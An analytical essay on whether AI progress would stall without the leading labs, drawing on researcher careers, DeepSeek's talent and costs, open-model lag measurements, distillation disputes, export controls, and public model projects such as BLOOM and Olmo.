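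The table leaves out laboratories that did not last, so it makes founding one look easier than it is. The eight researchers who introduced the Transformer are a fairer sample, because we can follow all of them. According to VentureBeat's *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*, by March 2024 seven had helped found companies and the eighth, Lukasz Kaiser, was at OpenAI. Of their six companies, Inceptive designs medicines, NEAR Protocol runs a blockchain, and Cohere sells its own language models to businesses. None of the six has led the field.

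Two of the six companies lost their main researchers to firms with far more chips. Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI after leaving Google, and it trained its own models at first. In 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, and Character.AI largely stopped building large models, which its interim chief executive said had become too expensive. Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Nvidia hired the team of Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another Transformer author.

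Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and two others founded Inflection AI in 2022. The company raised about $1.5 billion and trained models that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4, but it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Researchers could leave a large firm and build a strong model, but many found it hard to keep an independent company going.

The newest laboratories have much more money but have so far produced less. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion but published no research in its first two years, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). By August 2026, its total funding had reached $7 billion and investors were hinting at a first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That total is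 more than 50 times what OpenAI raised in donations.

This silence is partly deliberate, since Safe Superintelligence planned from the start to release no interim products. AMI Labs has reason to be slow because it is not trying to repeat what Meta does. Its founder, Yann LeCun, led AI research at Meta for years and thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Neither company is good evidence yet of how quickly former staff could rebuild a leading language model.

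Thinking Machines shows how fragile a laboratory can be when it depends on a few people. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with several colleagues in early 2025. One of them, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and had left again by June. Moves like these spread knowledge quickly between companies. If OpenAI closed, its staff would probably have new jobs within weeks, and the main obstacle to continuing their work would be finding enough chips.

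### The researchers behind DeepSeek

All these founders had worked at large American firms or at laboratories that grew from them. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful check because many of its staff had not.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by Zegart and Johnston in April 2025, traces the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations Zegart and Johnston could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

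The share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on how many of the 85 missing people had worked only in China. Even at 41%, a large part of the team learned to build a leading model without working in America.

The core of the team looks more international. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have had purely Chinese careers. Johnston and Zegart also found that the 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. So DeepSeek's researchers were not all trained in isolation from the United States.

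A career in China can also include time at an American firm. Daya Guo, a main contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, earned his doctorate in a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Recorded affiliations may miss shorter stays at such firms, such as internships. Everyone at DeepSeek could also read Google's paper on the Transformer and Meta's on Llama, regardless of who had taught them.

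The study is therefore fairly good evidence that, once the methods are public, a company can find and train capable people without recruiting them from the largest American firms. If those firms disappeared today, a shortage of skilled people would be unlikely to cause a long delay. The study doesn't show that the same people would have developed the methods in the 2010s, because all of DeepSeek's work came after the large firms had published theirs.

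The supply of researchers is also becoming less American. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If American firms disappeared in 2030, more of the people who could replace their staff would probably already be working in other countries.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

German science in the 1930s and 1940s allows a rare comparison of the effects of losing people and losing equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed thousands of academics, most of them Jewish. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Neither event depended on how productive a particular science department was, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could treat both as something close to an experiment.

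Waldinger (2016) found in *Bombs, brains, and science* that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and that the damage lasted. (The standard deviation measures how widely departments differed in output.) Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than the average loss, which Waldinger attributes partly to their importance for later hiring.

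There are good reasons not to apply this finding directly to AI, where it would mean that Google's researchers matter more than its data centres. Waldinger compares losing equal percentages of people and equipment, but replacing 10% of one can cost far more than replacing 10% of the other. A mathematician in 1935 needed little more than a library, while language-model projects, by Cottier's estimate, spend far more on computing than on salaries. Losing 10% of its chips would probably hurt an AI laboratory more than losing 10% of its rooms hurt a German physics department.

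Waldinger also measures the effect on departments rather than on science as a whole. Max Born lost his post in Göttingen and continued his work in Britain, so Göttingen lost far more than physics did. Similarly, if an AI company closed, it would lose everything its former staff went on to do elsewhere, while the field would keep most of it. The result is therefore good evidence that a firm that lost its best people would struggle to recover, but weak evidence that the field would struggle without the firm.

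Waldinger's related studies are more useful for early removal, because they separate established scientists from those still learning. He expected established scholars to publish less after losing good colleagues but found no such effect, according to Clarivate. However, mathematics doctoral students whose departments lost leading professors did worse in their later careers. If AI is similar, someone like Hinton might have managed well enough without Google, and the larger loss would have been among the people in their twenties who learned to train big models there.

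## Do companies that catch up within months prove the leaders replaceable?

Companies that catch up within months only partly prove the leaders replaceable. Developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now match the best American models roughly four to eight months after their release. This is good evidence that AI would keep advancing today if any one leading developer disappeared. But the followers could study the leaders' papers and products and train on their models' answers, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have taken to make the same advances without a leader to follow.

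### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On this index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of roughly one to five months. At times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as the leading closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

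Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because scores are uncertain, the comparison is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

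For example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

The lag looks even longer when measured in points. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

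Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four months to 14, which was how long a Chinese developer took to surpass GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American. The Chinese average is longer than the open-weight average partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models until 2024. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

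### Why other tests give different answers

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was two or eight months behind American models, depending on who chose the tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chose its tests, some of them unpublished, before seeing the results. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

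CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This puts all the models on one scale, but the choice of tasks still matters a lot. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

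The blog post *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. Open models were recently four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Flaws in the private testing may account for some of the difference, though. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests.

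The lag also varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a single range across many tests for its successor, GLM-5.3.

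These figures cover only the gaps that followers have already closed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. Nobody knows yet how long an open model will take to do the same.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between leading and open models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first strong agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but they base this on only three cycles, and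 the result depends on which model they choose as the start of each. *How far behind are open models?* concludes nearly the opposite, that the gap has grown since January 2025.

All these measurements start on the day the leader releases its model, so they understate its lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days to release Fable after training Mythos, the model it is based on, if that training ended in mid-February 2026. A follower that matched such a model four months after its release would be almost eight months behind the end of the leader's training, minus the time the follower took to release its own model after training it. Leading laboratories also keep some models to themselves, and public indexes can't include those.

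### DeepSeek and its $6 million model

DeepSeek, which people often cite as proof that a small company can do what the giants do, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale. That was more than half as many graphics chips as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2022. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money.

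DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a model that had supposedly cost about $6 million. The figure comes from its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek's published cost for V3 is the notional rent for 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips over about eight weeks. DeepSeek said plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. But buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost over $60 million, and DeepSeek had many more. SemiAnalysis, the firm where Cloutier works, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed either estimate.

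The training run itself does seem to have been cheap. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per active weight per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. To finish in the stated number of chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations per second, which an H800 can do.

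R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview and matched it on several tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still well behind on the tests they selected, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025. The usual claim that DeepSeek caught up in four months therefore overstates its speed.

By late 2026 DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers and no longer clearly the best. Its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by that April, but AISI then found GLM-5.2 better at cyber tasks. Cloutier and colleagues named GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as examples of open models good enough for serious commercial work. CAISI had already noted in its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. If DeepSeek closed, another Chinese company could probably take its place within months.

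But several of these companies are very large or depend on firms that are. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. It also bought roughly a third of Moonshot in 2024. ByteDance spends on a similar scale to Alibaba. Without the largest technology firms of every country, DeepSeek would be one of the few major followers left, and it would still need a chip supplier.

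### What the followers took from the leaders

DeepSeek's first large language model, released in late 2023, closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek wrote much of its own training software, but that software relied on Nvidia's CUDA and on PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for building neural networks. Like many followers, DeepSeek started with a working design and most of the tools it needed.

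The companies that caught up also knew what was possible. OpenAI kept o1's method secret but published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer. DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked, and its paper on R1 describes two failed attempts, one that rewarded individual steps of reasoning and one that searched through a tree of partial solutions. A company that knows a competitor has succeeded has a good reason to keep funding the work after such failures. Without o1, DeepSeek's managers might have concluded that the whole approach would not work.

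The method that DeepSeek eventually used was partly borrowed and partly new. OpenAI had published a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, in 2017. PPO usually needs a second network to predict how well the model will do, which takes up memory and computing power. DeepSeek removed this network. Its version has the model write a group of answers to the same question, then gives each answer a score relative to the rest:

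score of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Other developers soon borrowed from DeepSeek in turn, and Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 model on V3. Followers can therefore do original work, and some that could have invented their own methods may have copied because it was cheaper.

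### How much does distillation explain?

Some followers also trained their models on the leaders' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, and Google reported attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but outsiders cannot check the account records behind its claim.

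DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained many answers from OpenAI's models. People often reply that the American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, which may be a fair complaint about hypocrisy but is irrelevant to how much distillation helped.

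DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain too little text to fully explain how the company caught up. Even if each contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion, or about 0.01% of V3's pre-training text. But post-training needs much less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, so 150,000 good ones could make a real difference to a later model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a larger difference.

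DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation can work. The company trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47% for the other. But the Qwen model was far smaller than R1, and a model that is already close to the best has less to gain.

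Kimi K3, released by Moonshot on 16 July 2026, is a more disputed case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. Fable had been public for only about five weeks, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points to indirect evidence for the accusation. K3 does well on general tests but poorly on cyber tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain few examples of them.

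UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit 20 times and K3 never did. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber skills. And Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 could solve tasks on a hard test where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

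Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with them and supports restrictions on their chips. It has not published an estimate of how much worse their models would otherwise be. Even Just Security, which supports sanctions against the three companies, concedes that the gain from distillation is hard to measure from outside. Distillation probably shortened the lag, perhaps by months for some skills, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the laboratories' progress in catching up.

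### From an observed lag to a delay

To get from the observed lag L to the counterfactual delay D, we need two corrections:

D = L + c − r

Here c is the time the follower saved by learning from the leader, and r is the time it would have saved without the leader competing for chips, staff and customers. In the earlier example of firms A and B, L was always four months, but D was 12 months when c was eight and r was zero, and two months when c was zero and r was two. Cottier's guess that GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months is one of the few attempts to estimate c. For Chinese companies, r may be small, because a shortage caused by American law would not end just because an American competitor closed.

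If only one firm disappears, c is also small, because the followers can learn from the other leaders. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index, and Google released one that scored 156.6 two weeks later. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If any one of the three companies had vanished that winter, the best public model would have been almost as good. If all three had vanished, Chinese developers might have needed four to eight months to reach the same level. After that, they would have had nobody ahead to copy, so progress could have slowed.

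Small delays can also add up over time. Suppose a leader makes five advances, one a year, and a follower matches each one six months later. Suppose also that without the leader, each advance would take six months longer to find. The table gives the month each advance arrives.

| Advance | With the leader | Without it, if work runs in parallel | Without it, if each advance needs the last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
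| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| 4 | 36 | 42 | 60 |
| 5 | 48 | 54 | 78 |

If different groups can work on all five advances at the same time, the last one arrives six months late. If nobody can start on an advance until the previous one exists, the last one arrives 30 months late. An observer would have measured the same six-month lag in both cases before the leader was removed.

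The real history is somewhere between the two. Reinforcement learning for reasoning depended on earlier advances because it works best on a model that is already strong, as DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-weight model suggests. Training from human preferences also became much more useful once GPT-3 existed. Better chips could arrive without any of these advances, as long as somebody kept buying them. If three of the five advances must come one after another and the other two can proceed at the same time, the total delay is 18 months. It could be shorter if cheaper chips let more groups join the search, or longer if investors lost interest while they waited.

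### Export controls as a test of scarcity

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the US government banned that too a year later. In January 2026 the government relaxed the rules and began to consider sales of the newer H200 case by case. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own even less.

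The controls come closest to an experiment in which skilled researchers know roughly what the leaders know but have far fewer chips. So far, those researchers have stayed close behind. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 overtook xAI's Grok 4 after six and a half months with a little over 1% of the compute, although the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. These figures also leave out the compute used to generate any answers that the followers copied from stronger models.

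Scarcity encouraged some of this efficiency. To cope with the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data and arranged the work so that the others could keep calculating. But having fewer chips also limited its models. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less training compute. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

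The experiment is far from clean, because Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. They stockpiled chips before the restrictions and have rented computing power abroad. An American official claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted ones. The US government put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but the company's GLM models were still among the best open ones in 2026. Followers may therefore have had more computing power than the restrictions imply.

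It is also impossible to observe how Chinese companies would have done without export controls. The best Chinese models of 2021 came more than a year after GPT-3, so the lag has not obviously grown since the controls began. But with unlimited chips, Chinese companies might have matched or overtaken the leaders.

The controls limited the followers' supply of chips but left the leaders in place. In the early-removal scenario, everyone would have had fewer chips, and no developer could have learned from a better-equipped laboratory. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that a developer can follow with an eighth of the leader's training compute or less, but neither has had to make the original advances with so little compute.

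## Could universities or governments have built comparable systems?

Universities and governments could have built a system like GPT-3, and public projects did so about two years after OpenAI. They probably would not have done it first. Universities lacked the chips. Governments had the money, and the US government also had the chips, but none trained such a model until a company had shown what one could do.

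### How universities fell behind

Academic laboratories built around 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, company teams working alone built 81%. These figures come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for training compute among models of its time.

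The gap was even wider for language models and other models that learn from data without human labels. Of the 23 models with over a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest such model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

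The gap was smaller in everyday research. In 2021, teams with company members at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. But only about 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, so a well-equipped university laboratory could still do what most company researchers did.

Universities also contributed to leading models beyond the one that academia produced alone in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, companies and universities jointly produced another five, and Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models that year.

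These counts show who built the models, but other institutions may also have been able to build them. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, come closer to a counterfactual. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock that made graphics chips essential to AI research. They combined data from non-AI conferences to predict how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without the shock. They estimated the shock's effect as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

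The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than predicted, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The need for chips therefore seems to have hurt lower-ranked universities, while elite ones kept pace with the firms, partly by collaborating with them.

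However, Ahmed and Wahed estimate what would have happened without the deep learning boom, not what would have happened if the boom had occurred without the large firms. Without those firms, the elite universities would have lost their partners but kept far more of their staff. Paper counts also can't show whether any of these universities could have trained a leading model.

### What public projects achieved

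In four projects, universities, public agencies or a non-profit trained large language models from scratch, which provides a more direct test. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Main builders | Released | Training compute (operations) | Chip-hours for the main run |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international group using a French public computer | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 million (A100) |
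| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 million (A100) |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 6 million (GH200) |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million (H100) |

BLOOM began early in 2021, when Thomas Wolf of the start-up Hugging Face talked to the people who run France's public supercomputers. By February, BigScience had applied for 5 million chip-hours on one of those supercomputers, Jean Zay. The final training run took 117 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. French agencies contributed computing time worth an estimated €3 million (SiliconANGLE, 2022). That is a quarter of the cost of GPT-3's final run, mainly because chips had improved and the French state already owned the machine.

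According to *BLOOM* (2022), the BLOOM model was about as accurate on a standard set of English tests as the first GPT-3, which was by then 26 months old. BLOOM reached this level even though its builders had other aims too and trained it on 46 human languages. It trailed newer models, including later versions of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. Google's PaLM, already finished, had used more than six times as much compute as BLOOM.

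BLOOM was trained on a public supercomputer with much of its funding from public sources, but companies did a good deal of the work. Hugging Face coordinated the 30 working groups, and experts from Microsoft and Nvidia helped with the training, according to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022). The training software also came from those two firms. BLOOM's documentation, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the funders as the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations.

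A team at Tsinghua University built GLM-130B, a language model that handles English and Chinese. The team had 96 servers with eight A100 chips each for 60 days, from May to July 2022. They did not publish a budget, but at $2 per chip-hour the run would have cost about $2.2 million. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe more than 30 failed trials at full size and months spent finding out why training kept collapsing. The finished model beat GPT-3 by 0.9 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge and by 5 points on predicting the last word of a passage.

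Zhipu (now Z.ai), which Tsinghua researchers had founded in 2019, paid for the computing, and the two lead authors did part of the work as interns there. A university group could start a line of models that was still competitive in 2026, but continued the work inside a company with investors.

### Apertus and Olmo

The language model Apertus shows that a public project can have enough chips and still fall well behind. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre on Alps, a machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The main training run would have cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. That run took nearly twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, which had come out nine months earlier.

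Yet *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apertus scored 70.2% on the knowledge test MMLU. OpenAI had reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 in March 2023, two and a half years before Apertus appeared. Apertus solved almost none of the problems on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high school students.

K2-V2, a model the same size as Apertus from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 88.4% on MMLU and 70.3% on AIME in the same comparison, so public ownership does not explain Apertus's lower scores. The gap in mathematics probably came mainly from post-training, since Apertus had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its Swiss developers also gave up some performance for other priorities. They left out text from websites that objected to AI training and devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English.

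Ai2's Olmo 3 did much better with less compute. Ai2 trained it on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, solved 80.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with the 79.8% DeepSeek had reported for R1 eleven months earlier. But on graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5%, against 71.5% for R1. Olmo was therefore about a year behind a strong company model in mathematics and further behind in science. Each developer ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. The best closed models were further ahead. GPT-5 solved 94% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, compared with 78% for Olmo 3.1.

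The $2.75 million leaves out most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the team also used about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training text. The final training runs for the whole Olmo 3 family caused 647 of the project's 4,251 tonnes of carbon emissions, a total that includes manufacturing the hardware. Ai2 also trained Olmo partly on answers from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's open models.

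Money is a bigger problem for Ai2 than skill. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the institute in 2014, so its independence from technology firms depended on a fortune made in the industry. Its main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions, which prefers applied AI to expensive model research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. In 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the leader of its Olmo project, Hanna Hajishirzi, left for Microsoft. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, said that a non-profit funded by donations can hardly compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions on a model, as 陳 reports in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*.

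Ai2 also has a $152 million project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Ai2 was still publishing new models and tools at the end of November 2026. Without the largest firms, it would have needed other donors and other chips.

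### Protein research caught up faster

University researchers have been much closer behind companies in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding this shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a biennial contest to predict shapes that the organisers have not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of a laboratory measurement.

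DeepMind gave a short talk about AlphaFold 2's method but did not publish the details or the code for more than seven months. By mid-June 2021, before that release, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had posted a paper on its own system, RoseTTAFold. In a later comparison on recently solved proteins, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 and RoseTTAFold 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The university group had closed much of the gap with DeepMind in under seven months, although Microsoft donated some of the computing. OpenFold, a project led by academics at Columbia University, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy by mid-2022 with the help of the published code.

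AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. DeepMind published a detailed description in May 2024 but withheld the code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September. On a common test of placing drug-like molecules, Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. It performed about as well in their tests, and anyone could use it commercially.

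The groups that followed AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, needed little compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on hardware it described as roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips. By outside estimates, the training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, around 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. A good university group could pay for that much compute or find a donor to do so.

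Biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public database since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. The CASP competition gave everyone the same clear goal and a reliable score, and dozens of academic groups had been working on predicting structures for years. Public text for training language models was also plentiful, but in 2020 hardly any university group had experience training very large models, and the score to aim for was far less obvious.

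Even in protein structure prediction, academic groups trailed DeepMind. After the first AlphaFold won CASP, the field's biennial contest, in 2018, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged that it had made roughly two contests' worth of progress in one. That would put DeepMind about two years ahead of the trend. AlphaFold 2 then made an even larger jump. Without DeepMind, universities would probably have reached the same accuracy some years later. They would have had a much better chance of doing that than of building GPT-4.

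### Governments could afford it

Universities mostly spend what others give them, but a government can raise the money if it wants to. The US government didn't even need to buy new chips for GPT-3. In 2018 it opened Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, the type that OpenAI later used. At a fifth of their full speed, the time needed for GPT-3's training would have been:

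3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (27,648 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.2) ≈ 460,000 seconds, or a little over five days

Without the V100's special circuits for neural networks, the chips would have run at about a quarter of that speed, and the training would have taken three weeks. In practice, the training would also have required better software and many failed attempts. Summit's managers would have had to take the machine away from physicists and climate scientists for weeks. But they could have done the training almost two years before OpenAI published GPT-3.

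By 2026, matching the companies would have required a decision by a whole government. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual comparison. It cost about $2 billion in total. A 2009 study by the Congressional Research Service put its spending in the peak year at 0.4% of American economic output. For the four largest hyperscalers' estimated AI spending in 2026, the equivalent figure is:

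$540 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 1.7%

The four companies are therefore spending about four times as large a share on AI as the government spent on the Manhattan Project. A project with the same share as the Manhattan Project would cost about $130 billion a year today, slightly less than Meta alone plans to spend. That is less than the whole industry spends, but more than twice OpenAI's computing bill for 2026.

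In one way, the comparison makes a public project look easier to fund than it would have been. The companies expect customers to repay them, and part of their spending goes to data centres abroad, whereas voters would have had to pay for the project with no promise of income. The early models would have cost almost nothing by these standards, though. GPT-3 cost $49 million in all, about 0.0002% of American output in 2020.

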